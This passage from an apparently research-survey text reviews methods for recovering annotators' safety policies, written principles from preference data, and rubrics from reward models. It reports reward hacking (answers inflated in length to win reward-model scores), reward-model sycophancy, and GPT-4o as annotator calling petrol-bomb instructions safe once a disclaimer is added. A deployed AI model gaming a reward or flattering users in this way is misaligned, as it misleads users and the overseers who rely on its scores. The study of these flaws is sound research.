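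The alternative is a set of OR-of-ANDs rules, the same form as MedEthEx's clauses. A text is unsafe if it contains every concept named in at least one rule. One of GPT-4o's rules names only "weaponry", while another requires both "substances" and "drug consumption methods". For a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, "drug consumption methods" is enough by itself.

### Safe until something counts against it

Both kinds of model treat a text as safe unless some concept counts against it. Oesterling and colleagues argue that listing what makes a text unsafe is easier than listing everything that makes it safe. Assuming safety by default also prevents silly rules such as "text is unsafe if it does not mention food".

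Because no concept can make a text safer, the models also cannot learn some sensible policies, such as "weapons are unsafe, except in a history lesson". They can sometimes get around this if the list includes the opposite case as a separate concept. For example, if the list has both "model complies" and "model refuses", a rule can combine a dangerous request with compliance. But someone has to think to include the opposite concept. A reply to a suicidal user may be unsafe because it fails to suggest getting help, and the models can't represent this unless the list has a concept for replies that don't suggest it.

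The researchers wanted the concepts to be factual, with interpretation left to the annotator's model. "Weaponry" meets this aim fairly well, but the list also includes "harm", "unacceptability" and "offensive content". On WildGuardMix, another collection of labelled AI answers, "offensive content" has the largest weight in the regressions for both GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B. A developer learns very little from this, because annotators disagree about what is offensive. The program that marks the concepts has already judged what counts as offensive, much as the ethicists had to judge a patient's autonomy before MedEthEx could use the score.

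### How well the models predict

Oesterling and colleagues first tested the method on labels from five language models and on the labels that came with each dataset. From BeaverTails, they used only the texts about drugs and weapons. The table shows how the OR-of-ANDs rules performed on held-out texts.

| Source of the labels | BeaverTails: accuracy | BeaverTails: unsafe texts caught | WildGuardMix: accuracy | WildGuardMix: unsafe texts caught |
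|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 78% | 76% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 75% | 77% | 62% |
| Qwen2-7B | 71% | 53% | 79% | 48% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73% | 47% | 80% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80% | 72% | 77% | 55% |
| The dataset's own labels | 91% | 88% | 77% | 62% |

The rules agreed with the source of the labels on 71% to 91% of texts, and the regressions on 73% to 90%. These are respectable figures for such simple models, but the rules missed many of the texts that the annotators had called unsafe. On WildGuardMix, for example, the rules missed 52% of the texts that Qwen2-7B called unsafe and mislabeled 21% of all texts. Because the missed texts are among the mislabeled ones, Qwen2-7B can have called at most about 40% of texts unsafe (0.21/0.52). A model that always answered "safe" would therefore have been right at least about 60% of the time, compared with 79% for the rules.

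A more serious problem is that the rules' errors are as large as the differences the method is supposed to explain. Any two of the language models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the BeaverTails texts, while the rules mispredicted 17% to 29% of the models' labels. When the rules for two annotators differ, the difference may therefore come from errors in fitting the rules.

At least one rule looks like a shortcut. On WildGuardMix, the rules for both GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B classify any text marked "vaccination" as unsafe. This is probably because the few texts about vaccination (0.5% of the total) contained misinformation, not because either model treats the subject itself as unsafe. The rule would misclassify harmless questions, such as where to get a flu jab.

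### Alice, Bob and the edited answers

In the planted-rule test, GPT-4o generated the labels for both annotators: Alice, who treats weapons as safe, and Bob, who treats drugs as safe. The researchers then listed the concepts that counted against a text in one annotator's model but not in the other's. The concepts found only in Alice's model all concerned drugs, and those found only in Bob's all concerned weapons.

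The method passed this test, but the planted difference was about as coarse as possible. All the texts came from a category about drugs and weapons, and the concept list has many entries for each. Real annotators are more likely to disagree about subtler questions, such as whether a teacher may quote a slur. It would also help to compare two annotators who follow the same policy, since a method that always finds differences would have passed this test.

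For the counterfactual test, the researchers took texts that an annotator had labeled unsafe and used its policy model to identify the concepts responsible. GPT-4o edited each text as little as possible to change the policy model's prediction, and the annotator labeled the new version. For most of the edited texts, the annotator's label matched the policy model's prediction. In one example, GPT-4o changed advice on posting a bomb to a friend into advice on posting a gift and, as annotator, changed its label to safe. The new version still explained how to avoid getting caught, although under one of GPT-4o's extracted rules, "evasion techniques" are enough to make a text unsafe.

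In one case the editor left instructions for a petrol bomb unchanged and added a disclaimer that they were fictional and that nobody should try them. GPT-4o then labelled the text safe. Counting only changed verdicts would make this a success for the policy model, even though the dangerous content was still there. The edit instead showed that a disclaimer can make GPT-4o more lenient. An Annotator Policy Model can't include that criterion, because it assumes that nothing makes a text safer.

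Both tests also used language models as annotators. A language model that has just received an instruction probably applies it more consistently than a tired person applies a criterion they have never put into words, so these results don't show that the method would recover a human annotator's policy.

### Raters of a provoked chatbot

The human labels came from a dataset that Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues built to study disagreement about safety (*DICES Dataset*, 2023). In the United States, 123 raters each judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unacceptable. Safety experts also labelled the conversations.

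Oesterling and colleagues made a new list of 54 concepts for these conversations. It included what the user and the chatbot were doing, such as "model: changing the subject". They fitted OR-of-ANDs rules to each rater's labels and to the experts' labels, and looked for rules that a rater had and the experts lacked. Three patterns stood out:

- Some raters called a conversation unsafe because of what the user had said, even if the chatbot replied safely.
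- Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject and did not refuse or correct the user.
- Some objected when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic.

The researchers regard the first pattern as a misunderstanding of the task and the other two as signs of an ambiguous policy. These findings are useful to a developer, who would not learn them from a majority vote. But the questionnaire suggests another explanation for the second and third patterns. According to Aroyo and colleagues, the raters answered 16 questions, and the dataset counts a conversation as unsafe if a rater answered "yes" to any of them. One question was about engaging in or downplaying a controversial topic. A chatbot that changes the subject could be downplaying it, and one that asks a follow-up question is arguably engaging in it. These raters may have taken the question more literally than the experts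 did. Researchers could check this using the answers to each question, which are in the dataset.

(This way of combining the answers also means that a rater's label was safe until something counted against it. The assumption fits DICES well partly because the people who built the dataset had already adopted it.)

The raters who judged the user may also have had an excuse, because descriptions of their task conflict. Aroyo and colleagues describe the questions in their slides as being about the chatbot's last utterance, which the raters' screen highlighted, but in their paper as checking whether "the conversation" contains harmful content. Some of these raters may instead have understood the task but thought that a friendly reply to a racist was itself unsafe, which would produce the same labels. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their models show what annotators disagree about but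 not why. A researcher could remind these raters to judge only the reply and ask them again, and only those who had misunderstood the task should change their answers.

Their comparison with the experts also looked only for rules that a rater had and the experts lacked. Such a rule can only make the rater stricter. Yet when Aroyo and colleagues compared the experts with the majority of raters, the experts were usually stricter. They called 30% of the conversations unsafe that the majority called safe, and the reverse happened in only 4%. Explaining most of this disagreement would require looking for rules that the experts had and the raters lacked.

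Some raters may not have had a policy. Aroyo and colleagues excluded 19 of the 123 from their analysis for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. Oesterling and colleagues include ratings from these 19 in their total of 43,050. They also don't report how well the rules for individual DICES raters predicted those raters' labels on conversations not used to fit the rules, which one would want to know before telling a rater what her policy is.

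### Differences between groups

Oesterling and colleagues also fitted rules to the majority vote within each demographic group. Unlike the older raters' model, the Millennials' model had a rule against conversations that contained false claims and in which the chatbot was kind and changed the subject. In one conversation that matched this rule, the user insisted that the Earth was flat and the chatbot responded with enthusiasm for the wonders of nature. Most Millennials called this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

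College-educated raters had a rule that required false claims, manipulative or coordinated misinformation, a user discussing a possible action, and a chatbot refusing to answer or comply. It matched a conversation in which the chatbot seemed to recommend tea for a cough. The researchers suggest that these raters objected to the medical advice, which is plausible, but none of the rule's four concepts is about medical advice, and one requires the chatbot to refuse. The rule seems to have identified the conversation without describing what was wrong with it. With 54 concepts there are 316,251 combinations of four, so it would not be surprising if some of them matched one or two of the 350 conversations by chance.

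To check that such rules reflected real differences, the researchers took the conversations that group A called unsafe and group B called safe. They counted how many matched a rule found only in A's model and no rule that the two models shared. Distinctive rules did tend to match these conversations. But if both models fit their groups' labels perfectly, each of these conversations would match at least one rule in A's model and none in B's, so all of them would be counted even if the rules were meaningless. Testing the rules on conversations that neither model had been fitted to would give better evidence.

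Another study of DICES suggests that the main differences among raters are not between demographic groups. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read some of a rater's labels and write a short description of the rater's values. A second model used the description to predict the rater's other labels. On the larger part of DICES, with 990 conversations and raters from India and the United States, sorting raters into two profiles kept 60% of the useful information in their past labels. The profiles differed mainly in how sensitive the raters were to toxicity in general. With four profiles, the profiles were spread almost evenly across the demographic groups.

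An Annotator Policy Model could easily make a difference in sensitivity look like a difference in values. Suppose two raters worry about the same things but one has a lower threshold. She will label more conversations unsafe, and OR-of-ANDs rules can account for the extra labels only by including concepts that happen to appear in those conversations. She would then seem to have concerns that the other rater lacks. Value profiles don't fully solve this problem, since Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values could explain the same labels and that their model may select one arbitrarily.

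Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to the majority's model so that it no longer overlooks their objections. Because adding rules can only increase what the model labels unsafe, the combined policy would reflect every group's objections but never a group's view that something is acceptable. It would also include any rule that appeared in the data by chance.

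### Reasons that are not on the list

These models can't find a criterion that is missing from the concept list, however much data they are given. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, suggest what such a list might leave out. They asked 637 people to judge AI-generated images using categories such as violent, sexual and stereotyped, and analysed 5,372 optional comments. Many comments contained reasons that the categories didn't cover. People called distorted faces scary, complained about poor image quality, and objected when a picture didn't match its prompt. One image was supposed to show red paint over a sleeping man, and a commenter said that without the explanation people would think it was blood.

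Participants' comments can suggest concepts to test, although a third of participants left none and people's stated reasons may not be what drove their labels. None of the 54 concepts for DICES covers incoherent or badly written replies. If that is what bothered a rater, her policy model would have to explain her label using something else in the conversation.

### What annotators read

The program that marks concepts uses the whole text, but an annotator may not have read all of it. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded what people read while choosing the more helpful of two AI responses. The text was blurry until a participant moved the mouse over it. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs.

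They often stopped early. They skipped more words towards the end of a response, and more in the response they rejected (about 22 on average) than in the one they chose (about 16). In 54% of trials they reread something, most often the response they chose.

This gives researchers a way to rule out criteria. If a dangerous instruction comes in the last sentence and the annotator never uncovered it, that instruction can't explain her label, even if a policy model attributes the label to it. Reading patterns may also help explain disagreement. People who went back and forth between the two responses were more likely to disagree with other annotators, which de Langis and colleagues take as a sign of indecision. A developer might treat such a label as a close call rather than as evidence of different values. Rereading in general, however, was associated with more agreement.

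The average differences were small, though. Pairs of annotators who disagreed spent 338 milliseconds per word, compared with 315 for pairs who agreed. The participants were also judging helpfulness, and someone who is looking for danger may read more carefully or stop at the first alarming phrase. The method also wouldn't easily identify the DICES raters who judged the user, because everyone has to read the user's messages to understand the reply. Researchers could instead keep the chatbot's reply and replace the user's hostile message with a harmless one. If the rater then called the conversation safe, the user's message must have affected her verdict, although she might say it did so by changing what the reply meant.

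## Turning chat preferences into written principles

Developers often ask people to choose the better of two chatbot answers instead of marking a single answer as safe or unsafe. Each record in this pairwise preference data contains a prompt, two answers and a choice. Developers use these records to train reward models, and public leaderboards use them to rank chatbots. A reward model may predict people's choices well, but its predictions come without reasons.

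A single choice can easily suggest the wrong reason. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who typed "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both responses politely asked what this meant, and the annotator preferred the longer one. The annotator's written explanation was about tone. The shorter response seemed a little snarky, and its request to rephrase the question in English seemed dismissive. Without that explanation, a reader would naturally guess that the annotator wanted a fuller answer.

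With hundreds of choices, researchers can at least test a guess on pairs other than the one that suggested it.

### From choices to a constitution

In Constitutional AI, people write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge responses. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from the judgments and look for the list. They want the constitution *c*, with at most *n* principles, that maximises

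agreement(people's choices, the choices of language model *M* when it follows *c*)

Their method has five steps:

1. **Propose.** A language model sees one pair and the winning response, and suggests principles of ten words or fewer that might explain the choice. Each begins "Select the response that". A second prompt tells the model that the annotator was looking for bad responses, because one prompt rarely produced principles of both kinds.
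2. **Cluster.** A program groups principles that have similar meanings.
3. **Sample.** It keeps one principle from each group at random.
4. **Test.** A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair and votes for the first response, the second or neither.
5. **Select.** The program drops principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect ones, and keeps the top few, usually five.

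The ranking favours broad principles over exact ones. In 100 pairs, a principle that applies to 40 and gives the correct answer for 28 of them scores 28 − 12 = 16. A principle that applies to 12 and gives the correct answer for all of them scores 12.

Finally, the researchers give the finished list to a language model, the executor, which chooses between the responses again. They measure how often its choices match the people's.

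The third step can go wrong because a random member of a group may represent the group badly. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) reports that the method produced a principle about engaging with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce, and that such specific principles can displace better ones.

### Planted tastes and real annotators

Findeis and colleagues first ran planted-rule tests. The labels in one set of 30 pairs followed three arbitrary tastes: cats over dogs, one shirt colour over another, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. A second set favoured true, helpful and polite answers, and a third reversed those labels. They also used real choices from AlpacaEval, a collection of 648 pairs, each judged by four people, and a copy with those choices reversed. The table shows how often the executor's choice matched the label.

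| Labels | Without a constitution | With a constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary tastes | 38% | 87% |
| True, helpful, polite | 100% | 92% |
| The same, reversed | 0% | 84% |
| People's choices in AlpacaEval | 73% | 68% |
| The same, reversed | 27% | 66% |

The executor was GPT-3.5-Turbo in the first three rows and GPT-4o in the last two. In the planted-rule tests, the researchers measured agreement on the same 30 pairs they had used to find the principles, so only the AlpacaEval figures show how well a constitution works on new pairs.

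The method clearly recovered some of the arbitrary tastes, which the executor could not have guessed. The best constitution included principles favouring the cat and the lemon ice cream. It also favoured blue shirts, although Findeis and colleagues describe the planted rule as green over blue. That constitution matched 96.7% of the labels, which would hardly be possible if all ten shirt pairs had favoured green, so the method probably recovered the actual rule and the paper misdescribed it.

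With the reversed labels, one planted rule was to prefer false answers, but all ten pairs for it concerned the capital of the United States. The best constitution included both a general principle about inaccurate information and a narrow one about getting the capital wrong. The ten pairs fit both principles equally well, so better extraction could not have determined from them which rule was planted.

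The high score on reversed labels is also less impressive than it looks, because an executor with no constitution would have matched every reversed label in the planted set, and 72% of those in AlpacaEval, if the researchers had swapped its answers. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few principles favouring bad answers may lead the model to adopt an "opposite persona" that picks the worse response even where none of the principles applies. In that case, the constitution would work mainly as a hint to choose the worse answer.

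The constitution made GPT-4o slightly less accurate at predicting people's real choices. The model had already learned what people tend to like, and five short principles were a poor substitute for that knowledge. Findeis and colleagues did not expect an improvement here and value the list for what it reveals about the choices. The first principle in their best AlpacaEval constitution was to select the response with redundant information. They doubt that anyone consciously followed this rule, but a reward model trained on these choices might learn it anyway.

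They also used the method to investigate why people born in one region had ranked the chatbot Mistral-7b unusually high. They took 30 pairs in which these people had chosen Mistral's response over another model's, and the resulting constitutions mostly favored concise answers. But because Mistral wrote every chosen response, "select the concise response" would predict the choices if Mistral's answers tend to be short, even if people liked them for another reason. Testing whether brevity mattered would also require pairs in which these people rejected Mistral, or pairs of long and short answers from the same model.

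### What a dataset can measure

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) distinguish measurable preferences from expressed preferences, two things that a list of principles tends to blur together. Measurable preferences are the ways in which the two responses in a pair differ, and expressed preferences are the differences that predict which response people choose. If both responses in every pair take a secular view, we can't learn from any number of votes whether people prefer secular answers to traditional ones. The Moral Machine had the same problem because it left out the option of treating everyone equally.

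To find the measurable preferences, the researchers first convert each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that reflects its meaning, and subtract one from the other:

*d* = *e*(A) − *e*(B)

They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs *d* from only 32 numbers, about four of which can be nonzero for any one pair. It does this best if each number represents a difference that appears in many pairs, such as whether a response uses emojis. The number is positive if response A has more of the feature and negative if B does. This step doesn't use people's choices.

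Next, a language model describes what distinguishes the responses in five pairs with high values for a feature. To check the description, a second model marks which response in each of 300 other pairs fits it better. The researchers keep the feature only if these marks correlate reliably with the feature's values.

Only then do they bring in the choices, fitting a separate regression for each feature:

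P(A chosen) = *σ*(*α* + *βz* + *γℓ*)

Here *z* is the feature's value, *β* measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning, and *σ* is the same function as in the kidney models. *ℓ* is the difference in word count, which the researchers include because people in many datasets tend to choose longer answers.

The preferences extracted from a dataset depend on the responses people were given to compare. In two of their datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, people received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style and in whether they engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote four responses meant to reflect diverse values, and the responses differed more in content. Someone who compared the extracted preferences without knowing this might conclude that PRISM's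 participants cared about tone and Community Alignment's cared about ideas.

Bell and colleagues also found that only 2.5% of annotators' reasons in HelpSteer2, a collection of rated responses, mentioned safety, compared with 10.7% of the general statements about AI that people had written for PRISM. Annotators have little reason to mention safety when both responses are safe, so a constitution drawn from their choices may leave out something they care about a great deal.

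### How well the features predict and explain

Movva and colleagues compared how well their few named features and a reward model predicted people's preferences. They used the measure that Ludwig and Mullainathan used for bail decisions, on which guessing scores .5. Across five datasets, the features averaged .672 and the reward model .766. The features' share of the reward model's improvement over guessing ranged from 30% on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, to 93% on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare anonymous chatbots.

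They also checked the features against 5,000 explanations that annotators had written for their choices in Community Alignment. A language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The method had no access to the explanations, so the higher rate for active features is evidence that they are relevant.

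It is weaker evidence about criteria, because the comparison ignored direction. If the feature was "does not discuss AI" and the annotator had enjoyed the discussion of AI, the judge's instructions were to count a match. Active features are also, by construction, differences between the responses. Someone explaining a choice will naturally mention such differences, even ones that did not influence it, as Nisbett and Wilson's readers did when they explained their ratings of a job applicant. A stricter test would count a match only when the annotator liked or disliked the feature as the regression predicted.

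Movva and colleagues state that they can't be sure the features cause people's choices. They add that a model can learn a feature from the data whether or not that feature causes the choices.

One of their own findings shows why this matters. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability had a chance of winning 34 percentage points lower than responses without that emphasis. It would be easy to extract the rule "people dislike environmentalism", although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. In one typical pair, a user had asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting clothes or buying them second-hand. People were probably rejecting an irrelevant lecture. The method can't easily express that criterion because its features come from the responses alone, and whether something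 is irrelevant depends on the prompt. (Adding the prompt to the embeddings had not improved the predictions.)

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a way to look for such cases by sorting the data into clusters and measuring how strongly people favour or reject a feature in each one. The method keeps only results that show a preference in the same direction in both halves of the data. If people rejected sustainability in questions about clothes and websites but welcomed it in questions about energy, the simple rule would be a shortcut.

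An average can also hide differences between people. On average, Community Alignment's annotators disliked prose in place of a list more than any other feature, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred prose. A constitution for the whole group would lead the executor to give these people the format they like less.

Movva and colleagues compared the top ten features from their method with the top ten principles from Inverse Constitutional AI on each of five datasets. In total, 43 of the 50 features and 28 of the 50 principles reliably predicted people's choices when the researchers controlled for length and the other items in the set. The principles were often general, such as answering the question directly, and missed a preference in Arena that a developer would want to know about. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) applies much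 the same feature-finding procedure to choices made by language models.

### The vote against refusals

The strongest preference in the Arena data was against refusals. With length held constant, a response that refused had a predicted chance of winning 31 percentage points below that of one that did not. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, the losing response had usually declined a request for sexual or otherwise harmful content and the winner had supplied it. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, people tended to choose the response that refused a violent or illegal request.

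These results don't show that the two groups had different values. Arena's visitors write their own requests, and someone who has just asked for an explicit story is unlikely to vote for a refusal. Findeis and colleagues explain that annotators for the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF had to choose the less harmful response. The same person might vote against refusals on Arena and for them in HH-RLHF. A principle extracted from either dataset would partly describe who was asking and what the task was.

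Movva and colleagues regarded Arena's votes against refusals as undesirable and tested the effect of reversing some of them. They swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the altered data. Accuracy on the safety questions in a standard test, where guessing would get 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Performance in other areas, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not change reliably.

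This is a counterfactual test of the reward model. It shows that the votes in those pairs had taught the model to prefer unsafe answers, and that the feature was good enough to find them. No one asked the voters for their reasons, so the test can't show whether they objected to refusals in themselves or just wanted what they had requested. The researchers also replaced the voters' preferences with the ones they thought a reward model should have, rather than correcting errors in how those preferences were recorded. That may well be the right decision, but the extracted feature could not determine which preferences the model should have.

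Reversing the 1,000 votes also changed the leaderboard. Of the 30 chatbots, 16 moved by at least 50 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points. Some of the apparent difference in quality between chatbots had come from how often they refused.

### One list, two verdicts

A list of principles still doesn't determine a choice, because the principles can conflict. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into three roles. A discoverer proposes the principles, an annotator (here a language model) decides which response each principle favours, and an executor combines these votes into a verdict. In Inverse Constitutional AI, the executor is a language model that reads the whole list and both responses, so nobody can see how it settles conflicts.

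In an invented example, a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets. Response A is a detailed bulleted list that wrongly says the combination is always safe. Response B is one sentence advising the user to ask a pharmacist first, because ibuprofen can raise blood pressure. The constitution has three principles, each with a record of how often it matched people's choices when it applied.

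| Principle: select the response that… | Past accuracy | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| gives correct information | 70% | B |
| gives more specific detail | 64% | A |
| uses bullet points | 60% | A |

An executor that counts votes chooses A by two to one. An executor that follows the most accurate principle chooses B. Weighing the votes by their accuracy doesn't rescue the user either. If the principles' errors are independent, the odds in favour of A are

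(30/70) × (64/36) × (60/40) = 8/7

so A wins narrowly, with a probability of 53%.

A language model would probably choose B, because it has learned elsewhere that a medical error matters more than layout. If the people in the dataset also chose B, the constitution would get credit for predicting their choice, even though its list doesn't include the consideration that decided the case, how serious the error is. Even applying the first principle requires the annotator model to know something about ibuprofen.

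Clifford and colleagues measured how often this kind of conflict matters. They used six language models on three datasets, AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena, with up to 30 principles in each constitution. They also tested a refined method that tries candidate principles on a small sample, discards those that rarely apply or are often wrong, and has a language model rewrite borderline ones based on where they succeed and fail. The table gives averages on new pairs.

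| | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language model matches people's choices | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote matches people's choices | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Language model and majority vote agree | 73.4% | 78.4% |

The first two rows make the executors look more alike than they are. With the original principles, they disagreed on 26.6% of pairs, and exactly one of them must have been right each time. Since the language model was right 3.8 points more often overall, it alone was right on 15.2% of pairs and the majority vote alone on 11.4%. Both were right on only

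64.5 − 15.2 = 49.3%

of pairs. With the refined principles the figure was about 54%. For nearly half of people's choices, then, at least one reasonable way of applying the constitution gave the wrong answer.

Decision trees, which people can read and check, did worst with the original principles, at 58.0%. Clifford and colleagues explain why with a proof. A tree that reproduces a majority vote among *d* principles, where *d* is odd, needs at least 2^((*d*−1)/2) endpoints, because it can't output A before checking that more than half of the votes are for A. For 29 principles, that is 16,384 endpoints. A tree that follows the highest-ranked principle that applies needs only 59. A small tree will therefore tend to make it look as if people follow a few principles in order of priority, even if they weigh many at once. Craven and Shavlik's trees partly avoided this problem by testing whether at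 least a certain number of conditions held.

### What the words mean to different models

The executor is only one source of ambiguity. Clifford and colleagues also had all six models apply the same principles to the same pairs of responses. Two models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether a principle applied. When both applied it, they picked the same response 72.2% of the time.

They take this as evidence that models interpret the wording differently, but inconsistency within a single model weakens that evidence. When one model applied the same principles twice, its votes matched only 80.5% of the time. That 19.5% inconsistency is comparable to most of the 27.8% disagreement between models, and differences in interpretation add roughly eight points. Either way, the wording of a principle often doesn't determine its meaning.

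Refinement hardly helped here, raising agreement between models from 72.2% to 73.0%. The refined principles include more exceptions, such as preferring complete information "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". These exceptions show that two considerations can conflict, which the original lists often left out. But the reader must still decide how much detail is excessive.

Different discoverers also produced different constitutions. On PRISM, one language model produced principles about understanding the user's concern and staying in character. Another produced principles about inviting elaboration, giving cash-flow advice and not mentioning earlier recipe failures. With a language model as executor, the first constitution matched 65.7% of people's choices and the second 66.0%. People may have had all these concerns, but the scores are too close to justify believing one list over the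 other.

Another result suggests that the lists of principles may not have contributed much to predicting people's choices. When DeepSeek v3.1 Chat drew principles from AlpacaEval, at least half of its final 30 applied to none of the 128 test pairs. Where the principles applied, they were right 88% of the time on average in the training pairs but only 59% in the test pairs. Yet the language model that read this constitution matched 68.0% of people's choices, against 61.7% for a majority vote, an advantage that can't have come from principles that did not apply.

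### How much the list explains

One response to these problems is to collect better reasons. *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) has a language model stage a debate among personas about each choice, which produces several competing explanations where the original method made a single pass. It turns the explanations into principles and applies them with either a language model or a decision tree. On comparisons of creative writing, the principles predicted choices better on average than those of earlier methods. Language models also preferred the resulting constitutions, but that is weak evidence about the people whose choices the constitutions are meant to explain. A debate can bring up a reason that a single guess would miss, such as the tone of the reply to the "flurk" message, but it can't reveal which of the reasons the annotator had.

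Bell and colleagues use the annotators' own written reasons, which are more direct evidence, although people can be wrong about why they chose something. In a survey, 41 of 51 people preferred the resulting constitution for themselves over one from Inverse Constitutional AI. However, half the principles in Bell and colleagues' constitution came from the separate PRISM statements about how AI should behave, and people who preferred it often cited safety, ethics or fairness. When other people rated the principles one at a time, neither list did reliably better. The survey measured which constitution people preferred for themselves, and they could prefer one that explains their past choices badly.

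A researcher should also run the executor with no list, to separate the list's contribution from the executor's. Findeis and colleagues did this on AlpacaEval, and GPT-4o was right more often without the list. Another useful comparison would be a list from an unrelated dataset. If the score stayed the same with that list, it would be due to the executor and not to the content of the principles.

The best evidence that these lists describe people comes from executors that can't add preferences of their own when they combine the votes. A majority vote over refined principles matched 64.6% of choices on new pairs, well above the 50% expected from guessing, so the principles contain information about which visible features go with winning. People may not have been responding to those features, though, and none of these studies checked by changing a single feature and asking people to choose again.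 For formatting, at least, that test would be easy to run. A researcher could turn the prose in one response into a list without changing its content, and see whether the people who had rejected it now preferred it.

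## Turning reward models into grading rubrics

The reward models that developers train on people's choices between chatbot answers are usually language models whose final layer outputs a single score in place of a prediction of the next word. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are a reward model's scores for two answers to the same prompt, the predicted probability that a person will choose A is

P(A chosen) = *σ*(*r*(A) − *r*(B))

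where *σ* is the S-shaped function from the kidney models. Training adjusts the scores to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible.

Developers then train a chatbot to write answers that get high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Because this training searches for high-scoring answers, it also finds ones that score highly by mistake, which makes the reward model's errors more serious than a predictor's would normally be. The invented moderator's rule about new accounts was right about 98% of posts, but anyone who discovered it could have kept posting threats from old accounts.

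### Answers that grew longer

Length was an early example. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used WebGPT, a collection of long answers that people had compared in pairs. Training against a reward model increased the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) and raised the average score by 0.82. Among answers of similar length, the score rose by only 0.02, about 2% of the total rise. On two other datasets, 27% and 53% of the rise remained after the same comparison.

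They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded the chatbot only for approaching a target length. Language models acting as evaluators preferred the resulting chatbot's answers to the original's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for training against the reward model. On the other two datasets, the formula did one percentage point better than the reward model. Even if the evaluators liked long answers too, that can't fully explain the results. The answers trained for length averaged only 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the original chatbot gave an average of 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time.

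People picked the longer answer in only 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of .72 with length. The model had learned little from most pairs, and its few confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length. The rule "prefer longer answers" would therefore have described the model well but not the people. However, *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that longer answers often contain more information, so some of the correlation reflects something people want.

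### Biases in newer reward models

Developers have since tried to remove the preference for length, and some have overcorrected. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. They compared an incorrect answer with a correct one, then with a padded version of the correct one. Padding made the oldest model pick the correct answer more often, but it made several newer models pick the shorter, incorrect answer more often.

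Fein and colleagues also tested hedging by adding "I'm not entirely sure" to some answers. All five models scored wrong answers higher without the hedge than with it. When the correct answer was the hedged one, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

The researchers tested for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by taking questions that a reward model got right and adding a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compared 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt. Across several benchmarks and kinds of reward model, it found prompts where the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

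Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length and hedging by removing one direction from the models' internal activity. This did not work for sycophancy, because it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right. The scores also correlated weakly, usually at about .1 but up to .4, with how much an answer resembled the writing of a particular language model. People choosing between the answers probably wouldn't give this resemblance as a reason, and a rubric could hardly express it.

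### How ARGO writes a rubric

Researchers found all these biases because they already suspected them. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes a method that does not require knowing which biases to look for. The method, ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization), searches for a rubric, a written set of grading criteria, that leads a language model judge to the same preferences as the reward model. The judge stays fixed while the rubric changes.

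Let *p* be the reward model's probability that answer A is better, and *q* the judge's probability when it follows the rubric. ARGO looks for the rubric with the lowest average value of

KL(*p*, *q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal. Suppose the reward model gives A a 90% chance. If the judge gives it 85%, the penalty is 0.011, and if the judge gives it 60%, the penalty is 0.226, although the judge picks A both times. If the reward model gives A 55% and the judge gives it 45%, they pick different answers, but the penalty is only 0.020. The search therefore concentrates on the reward model's strong preferences and largely ignores close calls.

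In each round, a language model writes a batch of candidate rubrics, and the judge applies each one to a set of training pairs. Reinforcement learning then makes the writer more likely to produce rubrics like the best-scoring ones. The program also rewrites the writer's instructions based on what worked and what failed in the previous round.

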